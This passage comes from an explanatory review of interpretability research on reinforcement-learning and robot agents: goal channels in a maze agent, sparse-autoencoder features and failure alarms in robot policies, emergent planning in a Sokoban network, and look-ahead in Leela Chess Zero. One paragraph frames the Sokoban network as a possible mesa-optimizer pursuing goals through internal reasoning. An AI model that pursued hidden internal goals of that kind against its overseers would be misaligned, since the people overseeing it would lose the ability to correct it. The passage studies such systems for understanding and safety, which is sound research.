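Mini and colleagues conclude that the network's goal representations are redundant (several channels carry the same location), distributed (no single channel accounts for the whole effect) and retargetable (changing the location in the channels can send the agent elsewhere without retraining).

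It is less clear whether these channels represent a goal or just an object's position. The researchers also made a "cheese vector" by subtracting a maze's activations without cheese from its activations with cheese. Subtracting this vector from the network's activations made the agent less likely to go for the cheese, but adding it had no effect. Subtracting it often had the same result as removing the cheese. It worked in other mazes only if their cheese was within about two squares of the original position. Subtracting the vector therefore seems to hide the cheese at one location rather than reduce a general desire for cheese. The buzzsaw detector in CoinRun also tracks an object's position, and that agent avoids buzzsaws. Whether an agent approaches or avoids an object depends on what later layers do with the object's position.

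### How a sparse autoencoder separates mixed quantities

Often no single activation or channel has a clear meaning. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to superposition, in which a layer represents more quantities than it has activations. Each activation then mixes several quantities, and each quantity is spread over several activations.

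Suppose a layer with two activations has to represent three facts about a robot, each with its own direction:

| Fact | Direction | Activations at strength 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Arm near the bowl | (1, 0) | (2, 0) |
| Gripper closing | (−0.5, 0.866) | (−1, 1.73) |
| Bowl lifted | (−0.5, −0.866) | (−1, −1.73) |

If the first activation is −1, the gripper may be closing or the bowl may be lifted. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to recover the three directions from recorded activations alone, without labels. Its encoder turns the activations *x* into a list of feature strengths *f*, and its decoder rebuilds *x* by adding up one direction *u* per feature:

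f = ReLU(Wx + b),  x̂ = b′ + Σ fᵢuᵢ

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts both parts to minimize

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term penalizes errors in the rebuilt activations, and the second is the sparsity penalty, which favours using few features at a time.

In the example, suppose the rows of *W* are the three directions and *b* and *b′* are zero. For x = (−1, 1.73), the encoder computes −1, 2 and −1, and ReLU turns these into the code (0, 2, 0), so only "gripper closing" is active. The decoder rebuilds *x* exactly, and with λ = 0.1 the loss is 0.2. The code (1, 3, 1) would also rebuild *x* exactly, because the three directions add up to zero, but its loss would be 0.5, so the sparsity penalty favours the code with one active feature.

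The method works less well when many quantities are present at once. If the gripper closes while the bowl is lifted, both at strength 2, the activations are (−2, 0). The encoder gives (0, 1, 1), and the decoder returns (−1, 0), which is half the original.

Real sparse autoencoders have thousands of features, and researchers have to work out what each one means, usually without knowing which quantities the network represents. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, tested six standard ways of scoring sparse autoencoders for language models. Two were so unreliable that he advises against using them, partly because their scores could get worse as an autoencoder trained. He also notes that earlier studies cast doubt on whether sparse autoencoders work as well as supervised methods.

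### Features in a rule-learning agent

In *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders*, Tan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied an agent that sorts coloured shapes into four buckets. The correct bucket for each shape depends on which of two hidden rules is in force, and the two rules never assign a shape to the same bucket. The agent sees only whether the game accepts each move. It usually tries a move that fits one rule and switches to the other if the game rejects it.

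The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on the agent's activations, with an extra loss term that rewarded features for predicting the policy's outputs. For each concept, such as "the agent chose a circle", they then selected features for which the concept was true in at least 80% of the decisions where the feature was active.

| Concepts | Decisions with the concept where a selected feature was active | Decisions with an active selected feature where the concept was true |
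|---|---|---|
| Chosen shape | 78.5% | 72.2% |
| Chosen bucket | 100% | 51.3% |

At least one bucket feature was active whenever the concept was true, but when any were active, the concept was true only about half the time. This share can fall below 80% because each feature in the group adds its own false positives. One feature was active when the agent opened a game by putting a circle in bucket 1. This move succeeded about half the time, as expected for a guess between two rules.

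All of this evidence is correlational. Tan and colleagues did not change a feature to see whether the agent would switch rules, and they did not compare the features with simpler probes. The extra training term also makes it less surprising that some features match the chosen bucket, since the bucket is part of the agent's action.

### Testing features in robot policies

OpenVLA and π0.5 are robot policies that take camera images and a written instruction as input. They learn mainly by imitating demonstrations rather than from reward, but as in reinforcement learning, their actions have consequences many steps later. Researchers can often name a feature in a language model by reading the text that activates it, but a robot's movements come with no such text. In *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) therefore matched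 features to events.

They ran both policies on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks such as putting a bowl on a plate, with 50 attempts per task. They picked out key moments from the path of the robot's gripper and grouped similar ones into events, such as grasping or releasing an object. Each feature got a high score if its activation peaked, rose or fell at these events. They then switched off the top features one at a time:

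h′ = h + Dec(z′) − Dec(z)

Here *h* is the original activation vector, *z* its sparse code, *z′* the same code with one feature set to zero, and Dec the decoder. Adding only the difference preserves the part of *h* that the autoencoder failed to capture. The table shows the average success rate after setting one feature to zero, for three of the nine layers they tested.

| Layer | No change | Event-matched feature | Feature with high average activation | Random feature |
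|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, layer 31 | 68.0% | 48.8% | 63.5% | 68.7% |
| π0.5, image and language part, layer 11 | 96.8% | 94.2% | 94.0% | 95.8% |
| π0.5, action part, layer 5 | 96.4% | 0.8% | 0.2% | 73.0% |

In OpenVLA, matching features to events identified features that mattered more to success. In the action part of π0.5, switching off almost any highly ranked feature made the robot fail, so the failures are little evidence of what a particular feature means. The table compares only ways of choosing sparse features, so it doesn't show whether a supervised probe would have found equally useful directions.

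Some edits changed how the robot performed a task without making it fail. Increasing either of two features in π0.5 by half made the robot lift a bowl higher, by an average of 6.1 cm for one feature and 7.2 cm for the other, and the robot succeeded in all 50 trials. One of the features came from the random sample rather than from the rankings. On a physical robot told to approach red or yellow chips, scaling features changed how close the arm came to the correct chips but did not reliably control which colour it approached.

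Jin and colleagues found that a sparse autoencoder can lose information the policy needs even when it captures nearly all the variance in the activations. In layer 16 of OpenVLA, the autoencoder's reconstruction captured 99.9% of the variance, but when they replaced the activations with this reconstruction, the success rate fell from 68% to 0%.

### Can features predict and explain a robot's failures?

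In *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*, Rogers, Lin and Brown (2026) recorded OpenVLA in 500 attempts at ten LIBERO tasks; 51.6% of the attempts succeeded. They trained simple predictors to estimate during an attempt whether it would fail, and tested them on 95 held-out attempts. They scored the predictors by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen success (chance is 0.5). Predictors using sparse features scored 0.81, and those using the original activations, a simpler input, did about as well at 0.80.

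Part of this score may come from recognizing the task. OpenVLA's success rate ranged from 12% to 80% across tasks, and ranking all 500 attempts by their task's success rate alone would give an AUROC of about 0.70. Rogers and colleagues compared their predictors only with a baseline that always predicts the more common outcome.

A warning is useful only if the robot can still recover. To find when recovery became impossible, one study restored saved simulator states from failed attempts and let the policy continue four times from each. Before that point, warnings based on sparse features scored 0.71 and those based on the original activations scored 0.65, with widely overlapping margins of error. A sensitive alarm warned in time for 88% of failures but also went off in 64% of successful attempts. A stricter alarm reduced false alarms to 14% but caught only 33% of failures in time.

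The robot went on to fail in 29 of the 30 attempts where one feature was most active. In many of them, it had almost stopped moving beside a coffee pot. Rogers and colleagues did not change any features, and they describe such features as markers of an outcome rather than its causes.

Ahmed and colleagues matched sparse features to a fixed list of concepts, such as "bowl grasped" and "gripper about to close", and kept a match only if it was at least 90% precise on new attempts. In OpenVLA, no individual neurons or random directions passed this test. To test whether the features affect behavior, the researchers held one feature at a high value while the simulated robot moved. For 12 of 14 movement concepts, the share of steps in the named direction rose from at most 25% to at least 92%, while random features had little effect.

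In π0.5, the same test sometimes had the opposite effect. Increasing the feature for movement in one direction reduced the share of steps in that direction from 36% to 6%. Activation directions found by supervised probes also pointed the wrong way. A feature can therefore predict an action accurately even when increasing that feature makes the robot less likely to take the action.

Ahmed and colleagues also built an alarm from the named features. Its score is a weighted sum, so they can calculate how much each concept contributed. Suppose a gripper closes before it reaches a bowl. If "gripper about to close" is active while "gripper near the bowl" is not, this pattern suggests an early decision to close rather than a mistake about where the bowl is.

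In simulated tests with π0.5, the alarm reached an AUROC of 0.991 and gave false alarms in 3% of successful attempts, compared with 0.988 and 6% for an alarm that used all the activations. On a physical robot, the two alarms scored 0.70 and 0.74 in one task and 0.60 and 0.61 in another, but these scores were too uncertain to rule out chance. The operator had stopped failing attempts after about two seconds, which left little of each failure to detect.

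Explaining the failures was harder than detecting them. A language model that diagnosed failures from the active concepts named the right type in only 15 of 48 OpenVLA cases. Ahmed and colleagues attribute this to the list of concepts, which did not cover every stage of the tasks. On the physical robot, a supervised linear probe could decode every concept on the list, so the sparse features were not needed to show that the policy represented them. The advantage of the sparse features is that each input to the alarm has a name, so people can see which concepts triggered it.

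## Can an agent trained without a world model plan?

Unlike MuZero, a model-free agent has no learned model to search, so if it plans, it must have learned to plan during training. The best-studied case is a network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban. Its activations encode routes for the boxes many moves ahead, and researchers have traced much of the computation that produces these routes.

### The game and the network

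In Sokoban, an agent moves around a small grid with walls and must push four boxes onto four targets. Walking into a box pushes it one square in the same direction if the next square is free. The agent cannot pull, so a box in a corner stays there, and the level is lost if that corner isn't a target. Pushing a box onto the nearest target can also block the only way to another box. The agent still earns a reward for that push and runs into the problem only later.

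The network is a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), which Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. It has three recurrent layers and runs through all of them three times before each move. Each layer's memory has 32 channels, and each channel has one activation per square of the board. Most of the layers' convolutional filters, called kernels, combine values from a 3 × 3 neighbourhood, but each layer also receives a summary of the whole board. A small output network turns the result into an action and a value estimate.

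Guez and colleagues found that the agent solved more levels when made to stand still for a few steps at the start. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) report in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* that six of these thinking steps raise the success rate by 4.7%. In the levels that the agent solved only with the extra time, it pushed its first box onto a target about four steps too early when it started immediately.

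This looks like planning, but an agent could behave this way without planning. For example, its memory might take a few steps to settle before its learned rules of thumb work well. Telling these possibilities apart requires defining planning and examining the activations.

### Three conditions for planning

Definitions of planning in reinforcement learning usually require an explicit world model, which would rule out a model-free agent from the start. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, drop that requirement. They define a plan as a sequence of possible future actions, and say that an agent plans if it meets three conditions:

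1. It forms plans.
2. It evaluates them by predicting their consequences.
3. The plans influence its actions.

The agent may predict consequences by any method. A rule such as "push the nearest box towards the nearest target" can produce good moves, but it fails the first condition because it never represents later moves.

To test the first condition, Bush and colleagues had to guess what form a plan would take. They reasoned that an agent with a grid-shaped memory might store its plan square by square, so they chose two concepts that apply to each square. The first is the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square, and the second is the direction in which it will next push a box off the square. Each concept has five possible values: up, down, left, right and never. The correct values depend on what the agent goes on to do, so the researchers could fill them in only after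 each episode ended.

They trained linear probes on 3,000 episodes and tested them on 1,000 others. To predict the answer for a square, the smallest probe reads only the 32 activations at the matching position in one layer. It computes a score for each of the five answers,

score_k = w_k · g

where *g* is the list of 32 activations and *w_k* the probe's learned weights for answer *k*. The highest score wins.

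Most squares have the answer "never", so plain accuracy would be misleading. Bush and colleagues used the macro F1 score instead. For each answer,

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

where *P* is the share of the probe's predictions of that answer that are right and *R* is the share of true cases that it finds. The macro score is the average over the five answers. If 90% of squares are "never", a probe that always predicts "never" is 90% accurate, but its F1 is 0.95 for "never" and 0 for each direction, so its macro score is only 0.19.

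The probes did far better than similar probes given the board itself. Giving a probe the surrounding 3 × 3 patch of activations barely helped, so the information about a square is stored at that square's own position. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues used similar probes on the hardest standard levels and predicted over 90% of box movements 50 steps ahead.

Bush and colleagues also tested whether the agent stores its plan as an ordered list of actions, such as "left, left, up". They trained probes to predict the agent's action one to ten steps ahead. These probes read a whole layer and had 64 times as many parameters, but they did only slightly better than probes that read the board. The network therefore seems to store its plan as a map of directions rather than a list, at least as far as linear probes can detect.

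### Do the plans improve with time?

Bush and colleagues drew the probe's predictions as arrows on the board to show the plan, then followed how it changed between internal passes. The arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. Some routes grew forwards from a box and others backwards from a target, often several at once. In some levels, the first route led through a corridor where the agent could never get behind the box to push it. Over the next few passes, the arrows shifted to a longer route that worked. In other levels, the first plan sent two boxes to the same target, and a later plan sent one of them to a different target.

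These pictures are the main evidence for the second condition, evaluation. The researchers built the levels in them to make plans easy to see, so the pictures show that the network can revise a bad plan but not how often it does.

In a larger test, Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for five steps, which gave it 15 extra internal passes. Averaged over 1,000 episodes, the probes' predictions of the agent's later behaviour improved over these passes. The researchers then built levels in which pushing the nearest box onto a target seals off a corridor with another box at its end. To solve at least half of these levels, the agent needed no extra thinking steps when the corridor was 2 squares long, two when it was 10 squares long, and three when it was 14. We would expect this if a route grows a few squares at a time and has to reach the corridor's entrance before it can affect the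 first push.

The agent also walks in loops, and most of these seem to give it extra time to plan, though some may be accidents. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues recorded 13,702 cycles in which it returned to where it started, usually within the first few steps of a level, even though every step carries a small penalty. The accuracy of the decoded plan rose by 0.96 percentage points per step during loops, compared with 0.60 during other steps at the same stage of a level. Forcing the agent to stand still for six steps at the start removed about three quarters of the early loops. When the researchers retrained the network with a "do nothing" action that had a low penalty, it used that action in place of many of the looping steps.

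In *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers*, Anokhin, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in new Sokoban agents that make only one internal pass per move. They applied the probes to a two-layer network and a four-layer network. The four-layer network had the more complete plan at first, but the two-layer network caught up over the next few moves, and the two performed almost equally well. A network with less computation per move can apparently keep building the same plan while it acts.

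### Can researchers rewrite the plan?

The third condition needs an activation intervention. Bush and colleagues added the probe's weights for an answer to the activations at a square:

g′ = g + w_k

This pushes the network towards representing answer *k* there. The researchers tested it on 200 levels of each of two types. In one type, the agent could walk to the boxes by a short or a long route. In the other, it could push a box to its target by a short or a long route. The agent normally took the short route. The researchers added the "never" weights along the short route and the weights for the right direction at the start of the long one. An intervention succeeded if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the test with random weights of similar size.

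| Layer | Agent's path: probe weights | Agent's path: random weights | Box's route: probe weights | Box's route: random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random weights worked surprisingly often, and their results varied widely, with a standard deviation of 37.9 percentage points over five sets of random weights for the agent's path in layer 3. Some sets may disturb the short route enough for the agent to take the only other one. The comparison is most convincing for boxes in layer 3, where random weights almost never worked. After successful edits, the decoded plan also changed to the long route, which suggests that the edits changed the plan and not just the next move.

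Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues object that these levels are toys and that most of them need no long-term planning. They tested a similar intervention in about 24,000 situations from hard levels. Instead of adding a fixed amount, they changed the activations *h* just enough to raise the probe's score to a chosen level α:

h′ = h + p · max(0, α − h · p) / ‖p‖²

Here *p* denotes the probe's weights for the new direction. The edits redirected a box in 49.3% of cases but the agent in only 7.1%. For boxes, the success rate rose to 82.5% when a case counted as a success if any of the three alternative directions worked. The edits often failed when the new push would have left a box stuck.

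A difference in method may explain why these results seem to conflict with the high success rates for the agent's path in the table. Bush and colleagues edited whole stretches of a route and repeated the edits at every step, while Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues changed only the square where the box or agent stood, so the rest of the plan still pointed the old way. In a hard level, the agent's walk also depends largely on which box it has to push next, so the box plan may override an edit to the walk.

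### Single channels that hold the plan

A probe mixes all 32 channels of a layer, so it doesn't show which of them matter. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) inspected every channel in a separately trained DRC network and found that many can be read directly. If a "box down" channel is active at a square, the agent will later push a box down from there. They call channels like this path channels.

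| Type of channel | Number |
|---|---|
| Box movement in one direction | 20 |
| Agent movement in one direction | 10 |
| Movement in several directions combined | 29 |
| Next action, at the agent's square | 4 |
| Next action, spread over the whole board | 4 |
| Position of targets, boxes or the agent | 8 |
| No clear meaning | 21 |

The first three types make up the 59 path channels. Some of these channels cover roughly the next 10 steps, and others cover 10 to 50 steps ahead. The network needs both because two boxes may have to cross the same square in different directions. When that happens, a long-term channel stores the second push until the first is over.

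To test these labels, the researchers erased what a group of channels had carried over from earlier steps and let the network recompute those channels from the current screen. This removes a stored plan but leaves information that the network can get from the screen right away. Doing this to all 59 path channels reduced the solve rate by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Because the groups differ in size, the researchers also tested a random 37 of the path channels, which reduced the solve rate by 41.3%.

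They then edited channels to make the agent take a different action and measured how often this worked in 10,000 situations. The last two rows repeat the best results from the 2024 probes.

| What the researchers edited | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Next action, spread over the board | 99.7% |
| Next action, at the agent's square | 98.9% |
| Box and agent movement channels | 88.1% |
| Box movement channels | 86.3% |
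| Agent movement channels | 53.2% |
| Box direction, using a probe | 82.5% |
| Agent direction, using a probe | 20.7% |

The two highest scores are weak evidence of planning, since those channels hold only the next move and feed almost directly into the output. For boxes, the channels did only slightly better than the probe, and the margins of error overlap. Their advantage over the probe was much larger for the agent's own movement. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues conclude that the probes had also put weight on channels that merely correlate with the plan.

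### How the network builds a route

Because single channels hold the plan, the researchers could see how a route forms by looking at the kernels that connect those channels. The drawing below simplifies one of their examples, with two equally short routes. The wall is #, the target is T, and v and > mark squares where a "box down" or "box right" channel is active. The box is at *, where both channels are active.

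```
1. Start        2. Extend       3. Choose

. . . . .       . . . . .       . . . . .
. * . . .       . * > v .       . v . . .
. . # v .       . v # v .       . v # . .
. . > T .       . > > T .       . > > T .
. . . . .       . . . . .       . . . . .
```

In the first panel, kernels that read the screen have activated both directions at the box. They have also activated the squares next to the target from which a push would move a box onto it.

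In the second panel, plan extension kernels have lengthened each piece by one square. A forward kernel copies "down" from the box's square to the square below it. A backward kernel copies "right" from the square beside the target to the square on its left. Other kernels handle turns by passing activation between channels, so "right" in the bottom left corner strengthens "down" in the square above. The turning kernels have smaller weights, so the network tends to continue straight while it can. Both routes now connect the box to the target.

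In the third panel, the network has settled on one route. Short-term channels for different directions inhibit each other at the same square, so the stronger channel suppresses the weaker one, and the rest of the weaker channel's route fades. Here the "down" channel is stronger because its kernels have slightly larger weights. When the researchers removed the connections between the "down" and "right" channels in a level like this one, both routes stayed active.

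The agent movement channels then copy the box's route, shifted by one square because the agent must stand behind the box, and add a path for the agent to get there. The next-action channels pick out the step at the agent's current square and pass it to the output. After each move, kernels that detect the agent and boxes in their new positions erase the step the agent just took.

The network can also abandon a route that reaches a dead end. Walls produce negative activations in the path channels, and the extension kernels spread these along a route just as they spread positive ones. The route then fades from the blocked end, so another can form. In one 20 × 20 level, a route growing backwards from the target turned along a wall, hit another wall and faded back to an earlier junction, where a different branch replaced it. When the researchers made the negative values at that wall positive,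 the route went straight through it instead.

They repeated this test in 512 levels, at moments when part of a plan was fading next to a negative square. Making that square positive stopped the fading in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels and 48.9% for short-term ones. They point out that short-term channels also use negative values to choose between directions, which may explain the lower figure.

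The extension kernels encode where a box ends up after a push, and the negative values mark pushes that cannot happen. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues therefore describe them as parts of a learned transition model, although nobody trained the network to predict its environment. This finding concerns the weights of one network, unlike the proofs that any sufficiently capable agent must encode a world model.

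### Using the explanation to repair a failure

The DRC network trained on 10 × 10 boards, including the outer walls, and its output network accepts only that size. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues replaced the output network with a small probe that predicts the next action, which let the recurrent layers run on larger boards. The network then solved some levels with three to four times the area. But it failed on simple zigzag corridors on boards of 16 × 16 or larger, no matter how much computation time it had.

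The reason is that activation in the path channels weakens as a route grows, and on a large board it dies out before the two ends meet. If each extension passed on 80% of the activation (an invented figure, ignoring the network's other operations), about 4% (0.8¹⁵) would remain after 15 squares. Multiplying the kernels by 1.2 would raise the share passed on to 96%, leaving about 54% after 15 squares. Multiplying them by 1.4 would raise it to 112%, so every activation would grow as it spread, including those on wrong routes.

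When Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues scaled up the kernels that update the hidden state in this way, the network solved a 40 × 40 level that it had failed before. They give the factor as 1.4 in the main text, but in their more detailed account they report that the network solved the level at 1.2, while at 1.4 the plan got stuck in a loop and the other activations became chaotic. At 1.2, the network also solved zigzag levels up to 25 × 25, but on much larger boards the routes died out again. Scaling all the network's weights, or only the kernels of the path channels, worked less well.

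### Is this planning?

The remaining dispute is mostly about whether the network evaluates plans. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues distinguish having a plan from searching for one. They define search as generating several complete or partial plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and selecting the one with the highest value. In 2024 they concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not search. They could not find a representation of each plan's value. The thinking time a level required was also unrelated to the number of positions that A*, a standard search algorithm, had to examine.

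The later analysis found competing routes that are active at the same time and a mechanism that chooses between them, both of which had been missing. It is less clear that the network compares the routes by their value. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues started the network with two unfinished routes, 13 and 7 squares long, each missing two squares. The network chose the longer one, although every extra step reduces the reward. When the longer route was missing three squares and the shorter one two, it chose the shorter. The network usually chooses short routes because they take fewer passes to complete, and the strength of the activations does not measure a route's length.

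Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues nevertheless compare the path channels to a Q-function, though the comparison is loose because a Q-value would fall with each extra step. They also present the network as the first clear example of a mesa-optimizer agent. In AI safety, a mesa-optimizer is a trained system that pursues a goal through its own internal reasoning. The case for planning is much stronger under Bush and colleagues' definition, because the network represents future pushes, abandons routes that lead into walls and acts on the routes that remain. Someone who thinks planning requires comparing expected rewards could accept this evidence and still say that the network doesn't plan.

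### How far does the finding extend?

The explanation of this one network is still incomplete. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues cannot explain how the network decides to leave one box halfway and move another, and 21 channels still have no clear meaning. Sometimes moving the agent by one square, or slightly changing the shape of an obstacle, changes the chosen plan for no apparent reason.

The mechanism seems to recur across training runs. The researchers trained four more networks with different random seeds and automatically labelled their channels by how well each one predicted future movements. All four networks had short-term and long-term path channels and similar extension kernels, and most showed the same pattern of inhibition between directions. The channel counts for these networks are approximate, because the automatic labels only partly matched the manual ones on the original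 network. The F1 score there was 73.7% for box and agent channels.

In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave a group of AI agents a trained Sokoban network and asked them whether it plans, without giving them the findings of Bush and colleagues. On average, the agents recovered 75.8% of 11 findings. They did best on the findings that came from probes and did not discover that routes grow from both ends. This is weaker evidence than an independent replication, because Chung is an author of both papers and the original paper may have been in the training data of the language models behind the agents.

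Most of the evidence comes from one family of networks whose memory has the same layout as the board. In these networks, a kernel can represent pushing a box down by copying an activation one square down, so the design makes such a plan easy to learn. Bush and colleagues also examined a 24-block residual network, which has no memory between moves but still processes the board as a grid. Its plans became more accurate through the early layers, and editing them changed its behaviour. The edits were very effective in the first layer, even though the probes were more accurate in later ones. Preliminary probing of a DRC agent in a small version of Pac-Man, another grid game, also suggested planning.

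If a robot controller's layers have no spatial layout, researchers could not expect to find one activation per location, so they would first have to guess what form a plan might take. Bush and colleagues leave open whether a general-purpose network can learn to plan in an environment without a grid.

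## Does finding an algorithm in a network explain what it does?

The Sokoban network usually carries out the plan that researchers decode from it, but the Leela Chess Zero network can work out a good line of play and then choose a different move.

### Learning from a search

Leela is an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero. Its network takes a chess position and outputs a policy, which gives each legal move a probability, and a value estimate, which gives the chances of a win, draw or loss. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *Iterative Inference in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, describe how the full program uses both outputs in a tree search. At each position in the tree, the search follows the move with the highest

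Q + c P √(ΣN) / (1 + N)

P is the policy's probability for the move, N is the number of times the search has followed it, and ΣN is the sum of N over all moves. Q is the average value of the positions the search reached through the move, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win, and *c* sets how much exploration counts. Suppose *c* is 1.5 and the search has tried two moves. It has followed a retreat (P = 0.7) 15 times, with an average value of 0, and a sacrifice (P = 0.1) once, with a value of 0.5. The retreat scores 1.5 × 0.7 × 4/16 = 0.26 and the sacrifice scores 0.5 + 1.5 × 0.1 × 4/2 = 0.8, so the search tries the sacrifice again. Good results can therefore make up for a low initial probability.

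In training, the policy learns to match each move's share of the visits. If 900 of 1,000 visits went to one move, that move's target probability is 90%. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) reports that this network learned from an earlier model's searches. It can play without search by choosing its most probable move. A bot using only the policy of a slightly smaller Leela network reached ratings above 2600 on the chess site Lichess, far better than most amateurs. The network might play this well by recognizing patterns, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, or by working out future moves internally.

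### Three signs of look-ahead

Jenner and colleagues selected 22,500 puzzles that Leela solved but a much smaller network did not. In one, White moves a knight to g6, a black pawn captures it, and White checkmates with a rook move to h4. They count each player's turn as a move, so the rook's move is the third. Leela's network is a transformer that keeps a separate list of activations for each of the 64 squares, so they could look for the third move in the activations for the square where the rook lands.

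They began with activation patching. For each puzzle, they made a small change to the board, such as moving one piece, that spoiled the winning move but barely affected the smaller network's output. They then copied one square's activations from the changed board into the run on the original board and measured the log odds of the winning move, ln(p / (1 − p)). Copying the third move's square in layer 10 lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to take a probability from 50% to 13%. Excluding that square, the first move's square and the changed square, the most influential remaining square in each puzzle lowered them by only 0.55 on average.

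Jenner and colleagues also studied how this information moves between squares. The transformer's attention heads carry it, and each head has 64 × 64 = 4,096 links between squares. In one head in layer 12, they cut only the link from the third move's square to the first move's square. This lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. Cutting the head's other 4,095 links together had a much smaller effect. Other heads link squares that a particular type of piece can move between. In puzzles with longer lines, the researchers stopped the heads for the third move's piece from carrying information out of the square where that piece would land. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of these puzzles.

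Finally, they trained a probe to predict the third move's square from the activations. It was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% for a probe on a network with random weights.

The evidence is strongest for sacrifices. In 83% of the selected puzzles, up from 47% before selection, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually because it captures a sacrificed piece. The effects were generally weaker in the other puzzles. Jenner and colleagues do not claim that Leela looks ahead in every position, and they did not test whether it compares several lines.

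Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the tests to longer lines and found that Leela also uses information about the fifth move and, weakly, the seventh. In 609 puzzles that each had two about equally good lines, disturbing the third move's square in one line often made Leela more likely to start the other, which suggests that it considers both. The layer-12 head mattered more in lines that end in checkmate, while another head in the same layer was more active in other lines. Cruz could not determine whether Leela plans or uses sophisticated pattern matching.

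### Reading a move from every layer

Jenner and colleagues kept only puzzles that Leela solved, so their tests could not show whether look-ahead also works when Leela plays the wrong move. Sandmann and colleagues examined such cases in a November 2026 revision of their paper, using a method called the logit lens. Each layer of a transformer adds its output *f* to a running total. To read a policy after layer *k*, they remove everything that later layers would add and pass the result to the part of the network that normally produces the final policy:

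policyₖ = head(h₀ + f₀ + f₁ + … + fₖ)

Here h₀ is the encoded board. The formula omits some rescaling between layers that the method keeps. The method requires no training, whereas a decoder trained to reproduce the final output would tend to hide disagreements between layers.

The table shows how well these policies played against one another when each always chose its top move. It also shows the probabilities they gave to two moves in a puzzle where Black can force checkmate by capturing on f1 with the queen and all other moves lose.

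| Policy read from | Elo rating | Capture on f1 | Retreat to c8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoded board | 351 | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| Layer 0 | 609 | 45.7% | 0.02% |
| Layer 5 | 993 | 66.5% | 0.01% |
| Layer 10 | 1082 | 59.3% | 0.04% |
| Layer 12 | 1356 | 88.3% | 0.07% |
| Layer 13 | 1670 | 30.6% | 2.4% |
| Final output | 2268 | 5.8% | 37.0% |

Later layers play much better chess overall. By the usual Elo formula, the final policy should score about 97% against the layer-13 policy. But in this puzzle, the last two layers replace the winning move with a losing one.

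### Puzzles solved and then forgotten

Sandmann and colleagues call a puzzle forgotten if the correct move ranks first at some earlier layer but not in the final output. They collected 8,648 hard examples, all with lines of at least three moves. They also required Leela to give each of the player's later moves more than 50% probability when shown the position before it, so it could clearly follow the rest of the line.

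In 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, the winning line involves a sacrifice, though this figure partly reflects how the researchers chose the puzzles. In a general set of 10,000 puzzles, 57% of the forgotten ones involved a sacrifice, compared with 26% of those Leela solved.

The look-ahead tests gave results similar to those on solved puzzles. Patching the third move's square still had an unusually large effect, and a probe found the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles. For the puzzle in the table, cutting the single link in layer 12 reduced the final probability of the capture from 5.8% to 1.0%.

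Look-ahead may not have produced every forgotten solution. In the example, the capture on f1 was already the top move after layer 0, where four queen captures together had 98% of the probability. An early preference for captures can produce the right move without any look-ahead.

Sandmann and colleagues therefore tested how often the earlier solution depends on look-ahead. They counted look-ahead as present if patching the third move's square had a larger effect than 95% of patches to random squares, which was true of 85.9% of the puzzles they could test. In 2,068 of these puzzles, layer 13 still ranked the correct move first. Cutting the layer-12 link removed that move from first place in 29.9% of them, compared with 9.8% when they cut the head's other 4,095 links. Cutting a similar link in layer 13 as well raised the 29.9% to 44.4%. These are minimum figures because the information may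 also travel by other routes, but many of the solutions may not have needed look-ahead.

The value estimate was higher for the position after the correct move in 97.0% of the forgotten puzzles, but the researchers had to play the move and run the network again on the new board to get that estimate. The average estimated chance of winning was 21.6% in the original positions and 75.6% after the correct move. This shows that Leela recognizes a good position once it is on the board, but not that its value estimate for the original position already reflected the win.

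### Steering towards riskier moves

Sandmann and colleagues suspected that a learned preference for safe play overrides the solutions. To measure such preferences, they used Stockfish 8's concept scores, as McGrath and colleagues did for AlphaZero. A policy's preference for a concept is the average change in its score over all legal moves *m*, weighted by their probabilities:

Δc = Σ π(m) [c(after m) − c(now)]

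Suppose a retreat raises king safety by 20 points and a sacrifice lowers it by 50. If a policy gives the retreat a probability of 70% and the sacrifice 30%, its preference for king safety is the average change weighted by probability, 0.7 × 20 − 0.3 × 50 = −1. If the probabilities shift to 95% and 5%, the preference rises to 16.5. In ordinary positions from computer games, Leela's late layers shifted the policy towards moves that protect the player's own king and reduce the opponent's threats.

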